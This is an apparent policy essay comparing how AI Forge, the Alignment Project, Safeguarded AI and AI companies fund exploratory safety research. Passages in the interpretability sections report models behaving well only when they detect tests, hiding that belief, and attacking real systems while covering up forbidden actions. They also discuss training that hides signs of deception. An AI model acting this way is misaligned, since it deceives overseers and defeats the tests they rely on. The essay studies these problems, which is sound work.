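Winning teams get 12 months for their projects. In its request for information, DARPA described projects of $750,000 to $3 million or more, but the first cycle had a cap of $1.5 million, including overhead. At a university that adds 50 percent to its research costs for overhead, the cap would pay for about $1 million of research. The program separately offers access to frontier models and large-scale computing that few university teams could afford. The lead researcher must spend at least 20 percent of their time on the project, or about ten working weeks.

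A year is too short to recruit a doctoral student and train them in a new field, so it suits a group that already has its people, its tools and probably its main idea. Project leaders must also be US citizens or permanent residents, which narrows the choice further. Other foreign researchers can take part if they are approved before Pitch Day.

At the end, each team demonstrates its results to the Governing Council, which also selected the team. A team that expects to present alongside others with working tools will probably not plan to show that a popular method fails, even though a careful demonstration of this could impress the council. Each university negotiates payment terms in its own subcontract with Riverside Research, so how much a team could lose by missing a milestone varies by university.

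#### From 15 challenges to nine

DARPA planned to revise its challenges every six months. By November 2026, GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* listed nine challenges, down from the original 15, and included a fourth field, AI assurance. Interpretability went from five challenges to two, "Predict Emerging Failure" and "Establish Causal Accountability." The work on checking AI-generated science moved to assurance. The same page uses CAISI's new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

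The drop from five challenges to two doesn't necessarily mean less funding, since one broad challenge could attract more awards than three narrow ones. The change in wording is more interesting. Most of the old titles named a kind of research, such as automated interpretability, while the new ones name something a user wants, such as a warning before a system fails. This could help exploratory researchers by leaving the choice of method to them, but it could also shut out a team that wants to know how a model represents its goals and can't yet connect this to a particular failure.

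The frequent revisions are also hard for research groups to follow, because a group that has spent a year learning a method usually can't change direction every six months, as DARPA can. A 12-month project will outlast at least one revision, so a team may demonstrate its results to a council whose priorities have changed since the project started. A university that wants to continue the work has to apply again and fit its idea to the challenges listed at that time.

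It is too early to say what AI Forge will fund. GovSignals' *AI Forge* reports that the first cycle had closed to applications by August. The program's website then listed 129 participating institutions but no active projects or published outcomes. In November its front page advertised the second cycle and named no winners from the first. The program is therefore good evidence of what officials ask for, but it doesn't yet show how they choose between interesting but vague proposals and clear but modest ones.

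### The Alignment Project

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models and does safety research, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025. The project focuses on alignment itself, which is harder to turn into a product than a military tool for predicting failures.

The AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* starts from two broad problems, which are how to prevent AI systems from taking dangerous actions even when they try to, and how to design systems that don't try. The institute sorted specific questions under these problems by academic discipline, roughly from the most theoretical to the most empirical. It also invited proposals that addressed the main problems but matched none of the specific questions. This resembles the arrangement that the studies of energy grants and Air Force competitions point to, in which the funder names the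 subject and leaves the method open.

#### Tangible outputs from uncertain research

The application form required more certainty than the list of questions did. The AI Security Institute's *Alignment Project Application Guidance* allowed applicants up to 500 words to describe the problem and their solution, and another 500 for their deliverables and timeline. Reviewers judged whether each project was relevant, feasible, innovative and actionable, and whether the team could deliver it. A feasible project needed clearly defined objectives, methods and expected outcomes, an actionable one needed "clear, tangible outputs," and an innovative one had to go beyond incremental improvements to existing work.

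A researcher with a very new idea often can't define the outcome, so these criteria conflict. An applicant could reconcile them by promising a test instead of a particular result, for example a paper on whether a known proof technique extends to a new kind of AI system. So the amount of exploratory work the criteria exclude depends mainly on what reviewers accept as an output.

The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries.

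| Stage | Proposals | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Short application | More than 800 | |
| Invited to apply in full | 101 | About one in eight |
| Funded | 60 | About six in ten |

Most of the selection therefore happened at the short-form stage. Reviewers rejected some 700 proposals based on about a page on the idea and a page on the deliverables, before applicants could explain them at length. The institute had planned to send applicants their results only a week after the deadline. Such fast screening of short texts probably favors a clear plan over a promising but awkward idea, though it also removes many poor proposals.

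The 101 remaining applicants got much more attention. Each worked with a research sponsor for about four weeks to improve their proposal, and a panel that did not include the sponsors then assessed the result. The institute describes this help as sharpening each project's plan, budget and "theory of change," meaning the steps by which the research would eventually make AI systems safer. A good sponsor could have rescued an exploratory proposal by finding a test the applicant could honestly promise to run, though a more cautious sponsor could have made the proposal less risky and less interesting.

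#### What the money bought

The 60 funded projects cover fields including mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, and with £27 million available, the average would be about £450,000. The institute chose three projects to illustrate the range, so they show what its criteria allowed but are not a representative sample.

Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and their colleagues are applying the economics of rules and incentives to AI systems. One of their topics is memory. Engineers can build an AI system to forget a conversation, which can't be done deliberately to a person, and this may give the system's operators ways to influence its behavior that have no equivalent among people. The work is meant to produce a framework for thinking about such choices. It is exploratory safety research because nobody could have specified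 in advance what the framework would contain.

LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system called Scientist AI. One component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, and they communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. The project will have a system to show at the end, though establishing the system's value for safety will take longer. Bengio also sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board. Advisers don't necessarily have any say over grants, but the overlap shows how hard it is to find experts in such a small field who have no connection to the people they advise on.

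The third project could easily pass for capability work. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a new optimizer, the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training. Engineers can't currently predict which of many possible solutions a training run will reach. The new optimizer should follow a known probability distribution, which might let developers steer training toward safer models. The researchers will also test whether a change to the model's design makes training faster and improves performance. If it does, part of a safety budget will have paid for better training, and the speed-up will be much easier to report than any gain in safety.

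Some of this money came from outside government. The fund started with £15 million, and the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* puts OpenAI's later contribution at £5.6 million, about a fifth of the final total. Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and several charities also contributed. Each funder could review and score proposals by its own criteria, so the portfolio's breadth may be partly due to the companies and charities as well as the officials who ran the competition.

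#### Paying after the work

The Alignment Project chose adventurous projects but paid for them cautiously. Under its guidance, teams receive payments monthly in arrears, provided they submit reports based on their milestones. The institute would consider paying in advance only in exceptional circumstances.

Suppose a small nonprofit spends £30,000 a month on a project. It files a report after the first month and gets its first payment a month later, by which time it has spent £60,000 of its own money. A large university could easily cover that, but a group of four theorists without reserves might have to turn the grant down or ask for an exception. If a report is late or the institute questions a milestone, the group has to cover its own costs for longer.

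Researchers don't have to make a discovery for every monthly report. The institute and the team agree on the timing of reports while they develop the proposal. If the milestones are activities, such as finishing a set of experiments, the monthly report is mostly a nuisance, but milestones that promise findings would put the team's income at risk.

The rule probably has more to do with accounting than with any view about alignment research. The AI Security Institute's *Grants* describes the same payment terms for its Challenge Fund, which offers up to £200,000 for work on subjects such as cyberattacks and AI misuse. Recipients must also report progress against financial and non-financial "performance metrics." Paying afterwards is a simple way for a public body to guard against grantees who take the money and do nothing. But the same rule can still be harder on a team working on a proof than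 on one building a test suite.

Changing direction raises a similar difficulty at the end of the project, when the institute checks the final report to see "whether all agreed outcomes have been met." If a team agreed to prove that an oversight method works but found a counterexample in the fifth month, a strict reader of the agreement would mark the outcome as missed, however useful the counterexample was.

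*The Alignment Project*, from the AI Security Institute, offers grantees an alignment expert to discuss ideas with throughout the project, and the sponsors who helped shape a proposal may also attend its reviews. These specialists would recognize a valuable counterexample. But the guidance does not explain how a team can change its agreed outcomes, so it is unclear whether they have power similar to an ARPA-E manager's to rewrite a plan.

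#### The second round

When the government announced the first awards in February 2026, it said a second round would open that summer. By August, the institute said on its website that it was unlikely to run a similar program in 2026, though it expected to run further academic grant programs. The institute did not give a reason or describe a successor in the notice.

Without a stated reason, the change can't count as evidence that officials lost patience with exploratory work, but it still matters to researchers. More than 700 applicants had failed in the first round, and some of them presumably spent the spring improving their proposals. An economist or mathematician thinking of moving into alignment also has to consider whether a second grant will follow the first. The government had found a way to attract such people, but the change gave them a reason to wait. The terms in the guidance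 couldn't have protected them, because the uncertainty was about whether the program would continue at all.

### Safeguarded AI

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is a British funder modeled partly on DARPA. Each Programme Director designs a program around a technical idea and has wide freedom to choose, change and stop its projects. One of them, David Dalrymple, started Safeguarded AI in 2024 with a budget of £59 million. ARIA later also helped fund the Alignment Project.

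Dalrymple wanted to make it possible to use a powerful AI system without having to trust it. For a power grid, the plan would work like this:

1. Engineers, with help from AI, build a mathematical model of the grid.
2. They write a specification of what counts as safe, for example that the chance of a major blackout in any year must stay below a certain level.
3. An AI system designs a controller for the grid, along with a proof that the controller meets the specification in the model.
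4. A much simpler program checks the proof, and the grid's operators use the controller only if it passes.

The last step is about as easy to check as anything in AI safety, but the earlier steps are harder. Nobody had a mathematical language that could describe power grids, medicines and supply chains well enough for such proofs, and even a correct proof would not protect anyone if it relied on a bad model of the grid. The program therefore combined a result that officials could easily recognize with a lot of mathematics whose outcome they could not predict.

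ARIA split the work into mathematical tools, machine learning and applications. It planned to give £18 million, nearly a third of the program's budget, to one organization for the second phase of the machine learning part, which would develop AI systems to use the tools. ARIA dropped that phase in November 2025. General-purpose AI models had improved so quickly that ARIA expected to achieve more by extending the mathematical tools than by paying for specialized AI systems. It also moved the program's applications toward cybersecurity.

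The decision can look like a very good example of discretion. Dalrymple drew up the plan when general-purpose models were poor at formal mathematics, and by late 2025 that was no longer true. An agency with a fixed five-year plan might have spent the £18 million anyway, since the organization could have met all its milestones while building something nobody needed any more. ARIA was able to drop the phase before paying out most of the money. The decision was made by a manager who understood the field, and the evidence from ARPA-E supports giving such managers that authority.

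ARIA's shift to cybersecurity can also look like a retreat toward results that are easier to demonstrate. In cybersecurity, a team can prove that software will never make a certain kind of error, then invite people to attack it. The specification is comparatively clear, and software matches its mathematical description much more closely than a power grid does. Demonstrating that a gatekeeper makes an advanced AI system safe to run a grid would take far longer, and critics could always question the mathematical model of the grid. Cybersecurity was the sensible choice if ARIA wanted to show a success within a few years.

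This second reading fits the change in applications better than it fits the rest. ARIA dropped the large engineering project, which would probably have produced impressive systems and plenty of scores, and decided to extend the mathematics. An agency that cared mainly about visible results would more likely have done the opposite. Both readings could be true, since general-purpose models may have made the old plan obsolete, and the appeal of a quick demonstration may have influenced what replaced it.

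One way to tell these two possibilities apart would be to see whether ARIA keeps funding mathematical work with no use in cybersecurity. If it does, the new applications are an early test of tools meant for many purposes. If that work gradually disappears from the program, the tools will have become cybersecurity tools, and the program will have dropped its original aim of controlling advanced AI systems.

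Discretion also had drawbacks, even if the decision was good. Teams that had done nothing wrong lost their chance to build the new organization because the funder changed its mind. The new plan also relies on models that private companies train and control, at least for the work that the £18 million would have paid for. If those companies restrict access or change how they develop their models, ARIA will have fewer alternatives of its own.

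### What the three programs say about the claim

The programs are only limited evidence for the first comparison, between capability work and safety work. They are small. Even twenty AI Forge awards at the first-cycle cap would cost $30 million, or 0.6 percent of the $5 billion that the US government plans to spend on AI for science, not all of which is capability work. But a small budget doesn't prove neglect, because a government that valued the two equally would still spend much more on a large training run, which needs thousands of chips, than on a team of economists, which needs salaries.

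The US and UK governments are funding AI safety research partly because they want to use capable AI, as the AI Action Plan's military case for interpretability had suggested. DARPA hypothesizes that research on interpretability, control and robustness can speed up the adoption of AI by industry and federal agencies. When the UK announced its grants, its AI minister called trust one of the biggest barriers to adoption and said that alignment research addressed it directly. This support is conditional, because research that found a reason not to deploy a system would be harder to defend on these grounds.

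On the second comparison, between specified and exploratory safety research, the three programs rule out the strongest version of the claim, that government managers cannot fund exploratory work. The Alignment Project deliberately funded such work, in subjects as far from testing as pure mathematics. ARIA paid for mathematics that had no guaranteed use. AI Forge leans much more toward results that a user can test, though its first list included measurement questions that nobody knew how to answer.

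The weaker claim that officials fund some exploratory research, but less than its value would justify, could still be true. The pressure for visible results is greatest after projects are selected, in the demonstrations, monthly reports and final checks, and a list of funded projects can't show how researchers respond to it. An economist may win a grant for an open-ended theory and then spend the year on the part that makes a good milestone report. The three cases also have no control groups. Nobody gave similar teams the same money on easier terms, or recorded which projects the officials would have chosen if they had not needed to report on them.

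The Alignment Project's files could help answer the question. The institute received two versions of each of the 101 shortlisted ideas, one from before the researchers worked with a sponsor and one from after. Specialists who didn't know which was which could judge how open-ended each version was and how valuable the research would be if it worked. If the later versions were consistently narrower without being more valuable, the process would be pushing researchers toward work that is easy to report. If they were just as open-ended and better planned, the requirement for tangible outputs probably did little harm at that stage. The same specialists could compare the 101 ideas with a sample of the 700 that never got a sponsor.

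| | AI Forge | Alignment Project | Safeguarded AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the questions | DARPA, NSF and CAISI, after a workshop with AI companies and defense and intelligence agencies | AI Security Institute, which also accepts ideas outside its list | ARIA's Programme Director |
| How the program chooses | One abstract per university, then a Pitch Day before the Governing Council | Short application, four weeks with a sponsor, then an expert panel | Calls for proposals in each part of the program |
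| Money | Up to $1.5 million per project in the first cycle | £27 million for 60 projects, from £50,000 to £1 million each | £59 million for the whole program |
| How long funding lasts | 12 months | Varies by project | Varies by phase |
| When teams get the money | Depends on each university's subcontract | Monthly in arrears, against milestone reports | Depends on each team's contract |
| What teams must show | Results on mission-relevant benchmarks; a demonstration to the council | Tangible outputs; a final report checked against agreed outcomes | Originally, progress toward a gatekeeper; now, broader mathematical tools and uses in cybersecurity |
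| Who can change course | DARPA and its partners revise the challenges every six months | The institute and the team agree on milestones; no set procedure for changing outcomes | The Programme Director, within ARIA |
| What became of it | Nine challenges in place of 15; no winners on its front page in November 2026 | Second round promised for summer 2026, then unlikely that year; no reason given | £18 million machine learning phase dropped in November 2025 |

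## Whether companies manage safety research differently

The fair baseline for a state AI project is a company with rivals and investors, because much of the safety research the project would take over or displace now happens inside AI companies. There it competes with training runs and paying customers for staff and chips. A government could therefore manage exploratory safety research badly and still do better than the companies. Both may fall short of a university department or a patient charity like the Howard Hughes Medical Institute. Grant programs such as the Alignment Project need a different baseline. The Alignment Project leaves company teams in place, so it only has to fund work that the companies would not have done.

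Companies set themselves dated targets, though they don't send budget justifications to Congress. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records a February 2026 promise to develop an internal method for finding jailbreaks, which are tricks that get around a model's safeguards, by January 2027. The method had to match the combined efforts of the hundreds of outsiders who hunt for jailbreaks for rewards. Anthropic had only moderate confidence in the goal because research progress is hard to predict, but it met the goal in October 2026. This arrangement resembles ARPA-E's management of research, except that Anthropic chose the target, ran the comparison and judged the result itself.

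Finding jailbreaks is safety research with a specified goal, so it is easy to manage this way. Interpretability is a more informative case because Google DeepMind and Anthropic both paid teams for years to pursue a very open-ended goal, fully explaining how a neural network works. Both companies have now moved away from that goal.

### Google DeepMind's proxy tasks

In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team at Google DeepMind had stopped trying to completely reverse-engineer neural networks. They now pick problems that they think matter for making advanced AI go well, and they check their progress with "proxy tasks," which have objective results. Success at a proxy task should convince the researchers that they are closer to their real goal.

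Their main example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. On Anthropic's existing alignment tests, the model's rate of misaligned behavior fell to 0 percent, because the model had become better at detecting tests and behaved well when it detected one. Interpretability researchers found a pattern of internal activity associated with this awareness and subtracted it while the model ran. The rate of misaligned behavior then rose to about 8 percent. The researchers had repaired a broken safety test without coming close to fully understanding the model.

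The main evidence that DeepMind learned from failure is its work with sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activity into many features. The team spent much of 2024 on them and found designs that reproduced the original activity more accurately when only a few features could be active at once. But Nanda and colleagues could not say what a given error in that reproduction meant for anything they wanted to do. They learned more when they tried the tool on actual tasks. For instance, they had predicted that a classifier built from a few of these features would generalize better to unfamiliar data, but it mostly did not.

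The abandoned program produced plenty of numbers, and a manager could have reported falling reconstruction errors for years. The team gave up this easily reported metric because it had poor validity, which is the opposite of what a simple legibility bias would produce. Nanda, who leads the team, also told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that the most ambitious version of the field was probably dead, because he saw no path to a deep and reliable understanding of what AI systems are thinking.

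The new approach could still displace exploratory work. DeepMind's researchers may follow their curiosity, but the post's summary recommends that they start in a setting where results are likely to be useful, limit the time they spend and confirm what they find with a proxy task. It also recommends trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting, and designing new ones only when those fail. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a forum post, objects that methods which look inside a model take more resources to run than methods that don't, and still have to outperform them. The work that continues will be whatever performed best, even if it produced little understanding.

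A commenter on DeepMind's post objected more broadly that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, and might never have developed them if they had considered only plans likely to produce results within ten years. Another replied that the great majority of progress comes from incremental work. Both may be right about science in general, but neither had evidence about this team. Nanda and colleagues say that more ambitious goals might succeed with enough time and investment, and they don't want everyone else to stop pursuing them.

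No one in these exchanges suggests that a DeepMind executive demanded quicker results. But researchers know what their company values, so they could have felt pressure without such a demand.

### Anthropic's 18-month horizon

Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar shift a year later. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that the team had mainly tried to break models into understandable components and describe how these work together. Over the year before the update, it moved toward research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It still does some basic science on how models think and how they generalize from training.

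Several of the reasons concern needs elsewhere in the company. Models' written reasoning may become a less reliable guide for overseers, and Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than its earlier models at solving problems without writing anything down. Claude and other AI systems had also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Anthropic needed to find out why and explain the causes in terms the public could follow.

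The team also had a new tool that worked. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe how it turns a model's internal activity into ordinary text:

1. One language model reads a list of numbers that records activity inside the model under study, and writes a description of it.
2. A second language model reads only the description and tries to reproduce the numbers.
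3. Training rewards both models when the reproduced numbers are close to the originals.

Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, its auditors used the tool and found cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not mention it. They confirmed these findings with other methods. This check was warranted because the tool's training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward true or readable descriptions. According to Lindsey, Anthropic now runs monitors based on such tools in production, though they are not reliable enough to be the main defense.

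Anthropic had evidence that the older goal was difficult, too. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, August 2026) studies an obstacle that remains even after researchers have correctly identified a model's features. Because a model has to pass many features through a limited number of channels, some features end up with strong connections that do nothing useful. A researcher could easily mistake these for part of the model's reasoning. The study used a single-layer model, far simpler than any commercial system. It also shows that Anthropic was still funding basic work of this kind less than four months before it announced the new priorities.

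All this makes the change look reasonable, but the company may still have been under pressure to produce results that are easy to report, such as a monitor in production or an explanation of a well-publicized incident. It also gains commercially from this work. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, has written that many banks and other high-stakes users avoid AI partly because nobody can set firm limits on its behavior, and that better interpretability could help. DARPA gave much the same reason for AI Forge. Even so, if models are becoming harder to monitor, monitoring may be the most valuable work for a team that can read their internal activity.

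### New evidence for the older goal

One way to tell whether companies abandon an approach because of what they learned or because of pressure is to see what they do when it starts to look better. An opportunity to do so came in October 2026, when Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the AI startup Goodfire, published the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata argues that the field misread its best-known evidence that networks pack unrelated ideas into the same neuron. In one early image model, a neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was that the model had run out of neurons and was storing unrelated things together. Cammarata now thinks that most such cases are ordinary generalization, in which a neuron starts by representing one idea and comes to represent related ones.

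In 2023 a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7 percent of a language model's neurons, even by its most generous measure. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a newer model that anyone can download, he estimates that roughly 90 percent have one main function, counting each neuron's positive and negative activity separately. The two numbers aren't directly comparable because the tools and models differ, and Cammarata warns that the second depends on the thresholds he sets. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper from Goodfire (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports that short descriptions can capture what neurons do and help predict when they will be active.

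Other researchers were divided. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing an article in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford thought the essay was little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of the best models.

Anthropic announced its priorities several weeks later, but its change had been under way for a year, and a disputed essay is a weak reason to reverse it. The announcement is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic had lost interest in whether the ambitious goal could succeed. OpenAI's behavior is more surprising. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that the company discussed buying Goodfire or working with it, and that its chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. So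 a large company under heavy commercial pressure was attracted to ambitious interpretability while two of its rivals were leaving it, though interest in a deal is not a commitment to fund the work for years.

These cases weaken the claim that governments disfavor exploratory work more than companies do. Both teams now favor work with near-term benefits, although no legislature asked them for annual results. Anthropic's horizon of 6 to 18 months is about the same as the 12 months of an AI Forge award. The main difference is that the companies backed different approaches, so one could support an idea that another had dropped.

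### OpenAI's 20 percent

OpenAI had already tried to protect exploratory research by pledging it a fixed share of compute, or computing power. In July 2023 it created a team, led by Jan Leike and its then chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, to work on "superalignment," the problem of aligning AI systems much more capable than people. The team aimed to solve the core technical problems within four years, and OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the compute it had secured to date. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) lists the pledge as a forerunner of recent proposals to reserve compute for safety.

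The team produced some early research, including experiments on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. In May 2024 both leaders left, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its members to other groups. The team had lasted about ten months, less time than an AI Forge award. Leike wrote that it had sometimes struggled to get compute and that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products." *Fortune* reported the same month, citing unnamed sources, that the team never received anything close to 20 percent and that the company's leaders had repeatedly refused its requests for chips.

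The pledge sounded precise, but it left out when the compute would arrive. One reading was a fifth of the 2023 total, spread evenly over the four years. Suppose that total was 100 units, and that the company's compute then doubled every year. The team would get 5 units a year:

| Year of the pledge | Company's compute | Team's compute | Team's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 5 | 5% |
| Second | 200 | 5 | 2.5% |
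| Third | 400 | 5 | 1.25% |
| Fourth | 800 | 5 | 0.6% |

Under another reading, the company could supply almost nothing for three years and still meet its commitment in the fourth. OpenAI published no accounts that would have let an outsider check whether it complied under either reading. In this case, a commitment that was easier to check, with yearly amounts and an auditor, would probably have helped the exploratory team.

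A bias against research whose results are hard to report was probably not the main reason for the failure. OpenAI had a simpler reason to refuse the team chips, because it had too few of them and needed them for products that customers wanted. Sutskever had also joined the board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman in November 2023, which must have weakened the team's position. The case still shows that a company can abandon exploratory safety research at least as quickly as a government can.

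### Counting compute for safety

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, studied which uses should lose compute if a regulator makes a company devote more of it to safety. In Gan's model, one company divides its compute between capability research, safety research and customers, initially in shares of 50, 5 and 45 percent. Total compute doubles every six months, and at these shares the company reaches its most advanced AI system after 18 months.

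Danger rises with capability, and safety research builds knowledge that reduces all later danger. The regulator tries to minimize the chance of a catastrophe, but it is not allowed to deprive customers of more than a fixed amount of service or delay any stage of development by more than 12 months. The 12-month limit represents the risk that a rival overtakes the company.

If the regulator wanted to double the safety share to 10 percent, it could take the extra 5 percentage points from customers or from capability research. Taking them from customers would cut their compute by a ninth and keep development on schedule. If they came from capability research, the pace would fall by about 5 percent, because research slows less than its compute shrinks in this model, and the company would finish in 18.6 months instead of 18. Safety researchers would gain time, but customers would wait longer for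 the finished system and for the chips that capability research would free up when it ended.

The main result is that the better source of compute depends on how much of the company's compute can serve customers once development ends. In the baseline case, the compute should come from customers if their share would then be above 63.5 percent, and capability research should contribute too if it would be lower. Their share would rise to 95 percent if every freed chip could serve customers at once, but stay at 45 percent if none could. The better source also depends on the size of the research share. Gan notes that at one frontier company at least 73 percent of compute spending in 2026 went to something other than paying customers. With a research share that high, capability research would be the better source even if customers could use every chip it released.

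Safety spending also works best early, when it protects against more of the danger still to come. If a catastrophe has a 75 percent chance at full speed, extra safety research paid for by customers and concentrated early cuts that chance to 51 percent. If the chance is 25 percent, the same research cuts it to 14 percent. These numbers depend on a scenario's assumptions and are not forecasts.

A regulator would have to enforce the shares, which Gan acknowledges is hard. Officials can count chips, and cloud providers can see whether a job trains a model or serves customers, but it is harder to tell whether a training experiment is for safety. Research with a real safety purpose may also make models more capable, as the Stanford optimizer funded by the Alignment Project might. Gan's model includes this overlap but not the difficulty of identifying safety experiments. Gan finds that a regulator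 loses little by fixing a constant share before it knows how well safety research works, unless safety work also advances capability. In that case, a fixed share can speed up or slow down development in ways the regulator would have wanted to know about first.

The model does not account for a company that mislabels its work. Suppose the regulator requires a safety share of 15 percent, and a company with a 5 percent share meets the requirement partly by relabeling 5 points of its training-efficiency experiments as safety work. Its reported share rises to 15 percent, but its real share rises only to 10. A state that owned the laboratory could inspect the experiments more easily than an outside regulator could, but its own managers might have the same reason to relabel them.

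Compute is also a poor measure of support for some exploratory research. Gan treats safety knowledge as a single quantity that grows with the share of compute devoted to it. Large interpretability experiments may need thousands of chips, but a mathematician working on alignment theory may need almost none. A laboratory could therefore meet a high compute target with automated red-teaming and employ no theorists.

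### What would change under state management

A state project would not need its AI models to earn money. Gan quotes Anthropic's description of its compute as "a single, fungible pool" for research, model development, customers and internal use, and adds that demand has historically exceeded what the company has. Any chip that an interpretability team uses could instead be serving a paying customer. A state laboratory might face similar demand for compute from defense and intelligence agencies, but it would not lose revenue by making them wait.

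A government funder could also have a mandate to do research that benefits everyone. A company pays the full cost of an alignment discovery while its rivals share the benefit, and DARPA started AI Forge on the premise that industry will neglect such work. The history of interpretability research makes this premise less convincing, because Anthropic and Google DeepMind funded ambitious work for years and published much of it, including methods that competitors then used.

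Government laboratories can also keep pursuing a goal after missing a deadline. The National Ignition Facility, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, was supposed to produce a fusion reaction by the end of fiscal 2012 that released more energy than its lasers delivered to the fuel target. It missed the deadline, kept working and succeeded in December 2022. Few companies would have waited that long. But the facility also helped maintain American nuclear weapons, so Congress had a reason to fund it that didn't depend on the fusion result. To keep its funding after a similar failure, an alignment group would need a second purpose of this kind or legislators who cared a great deal about alignment.

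The disadvantages of state management come mostly from the budget and from politics. Annual appropriations would make it hard to promise a team long-term support. Auditors would probably criticize spending on a failed idea more than spending on a completed training run. A new administration could change the project's aims, as happened when officials asked Energy Department teams to "rescope" their work.

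Companies also reverse their decisions, and OpenAI did so within a year. But researchers who lose their place at one company can often take their ideas to another. Leike, for example, moved to Anthropic and continued to work on alignment. If one state project controlled most of the country's advanced chips, researchers who disagreed with its priorities would have nowhere comparable to go.

Secrecy could do still more damage, because a classified project would hide its methods from most of the people able to find mistakes in them. Sparse autoencoders became popular largely because Anthropic published encouraging results in 2023. DeepMind tried them on practical tasks, found serious weaknesses and published those too. Cammarata could question the whole line of work because the early papers were public and he could examine a downloadable model. Managers of a classified project would have to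 judge exploratory research with a small group of cleared reviewers, many of them the researchers' colleagues. Work measured by benchmarks would suffer less, since an official can read a score without understanding how the team produced it. Secrecy might therefore strengthen a legibility bias even if nobody intended it to, though companies already keep many of their own methods secret.

### One project with several safety teams

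*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers how the US government should run a single project to build artificial general intelligence. It draws on interviews with experts in AI safety and governance, and takes no position on whether the government should create such a project. Its most useful proposal for exploratory research is to give each safety agenda its own team, because nobody knows which agendas will produce results. Separate teams would give one organization some of the variety that now exists between companies.

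The teams would meet regularly to compare results, and could merge if one direction looked especially promising. Merging could be a sensible way to concentrate talent, but the direction that looks most promising after a year may just be the one with the clearest demonstration. In early 2024, for example, a project might have merged its interpretability teams around sparse autoencoders. The proposal doesn't specify how long a team may go without results or who could stop a merger.

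Hastings-Woodhouse also wants the project to keep assessing how hard alignment is. It would use clear metrics to track problems such as deception, reward hacking and jailbreaks, and check whether methods for reducing them still worked on larger models. If they didn't, the government would have a reason to stop before building something it couldn't control. These metrics would be used to judge the whole project rather than to rank its teams. They would be more trustworthy if no team's renewal depended on them, because a team can reduce the number of recorded cases of deception by training a model to hide the signs.

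Technical teams would report to the project's leaders, internal auditors, and a separate group that estimates the risk of catastrophe. They would report regularly, perhaps every quarter, after each large increase in compute, and whenever a model showed an ability on a fixed list. These reports would be about danger, so they need not require a safety researcher to promise a discovery. Before each new stage, the developers would have to present a safety case, an evidence-backed argument that it is safe to continue.

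A board of technical experts, authorized by Congress, could refuse permission to train a new model. One of the conditions behind the Columbia accident was that engineers had to prove the shuttle was in danger. The board would reverse that burden by requiring the training team to prove that its model was safe, and an unexplained result from an interpretability team could be enough to delay a release. However, the board's power would cover models and their permissions, and the proposal gives it no separate budget to sustain an unfashionable research team.

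## Arrangements that protect exploratory work

A board that can veto a training run gives safety researchers influence, but it doesn't pay their salaries. Exploratory teams also need funding that continues through a year without easily reported results. Public funders have several ways to provide it, though they developed them for other sciences.

### Discretionary money at the national laboratories

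Under Laboratory Directed Research and Development (LDRD), the US Energy Department's laboratories spend part of their budgets on projects their own staff propose. Each laboratory adds a percentage charge to its work for sponsors and puts the money in a separate account. If a sponsor orders $1 million of work at a laboratory with a 5 percent rate, about $50,000 goes to research the sponsor did not choose.

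The Department of Energy's *Fiscal Year 2025 Report to Congress* (2026) puts the total at $1.01 billion for 2,648 projects, or about $380,000 each. That was 4.25 percent of the 17 laboratories' cost base, but the rate ranged from 0.74 percent at Fermilab, which studies particle physics, to 5.92 percent at Lawrence Livermore, which designs nuclear weapons. Livermore and the other two weapons laboratories, Los Alamos and Sandia, spent two-thirds of the money. The U.S. Code's *Laboratory-directed research and development programs* requires the department to give national security laboratories between 5 and 7 percent of their national security funds for this purpose, and lets each laboratory's director choose the projects. Other laboratories can spend up to 6 percent and have no minimum.

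Directors rely on reviewers to choose projects. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's Laboratory Directed Research and Development Program* (2014) describes the usual process at Livermore. A researcher submits a short proposal, which reviewers check against the laboratory's strategy. If they endorse it, the researcher writes a full proposal, and a committee of peers judges its technical merit. The department must also approve each project before work starts.

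LDRD mainly solves the problem of the budget calendar, because a researcher with a new idea can enter the laboratory's next annual competition instead of setting a target two years ahead and defending it to the president's budget office. The Department of Energy order that now governs the program, *Laboratory Directed Research and Development* (2026), aims to keep the laboratories scientifically strong, help them respond to new problems, and attract staff, none of which requires any individual project to make a discovery.

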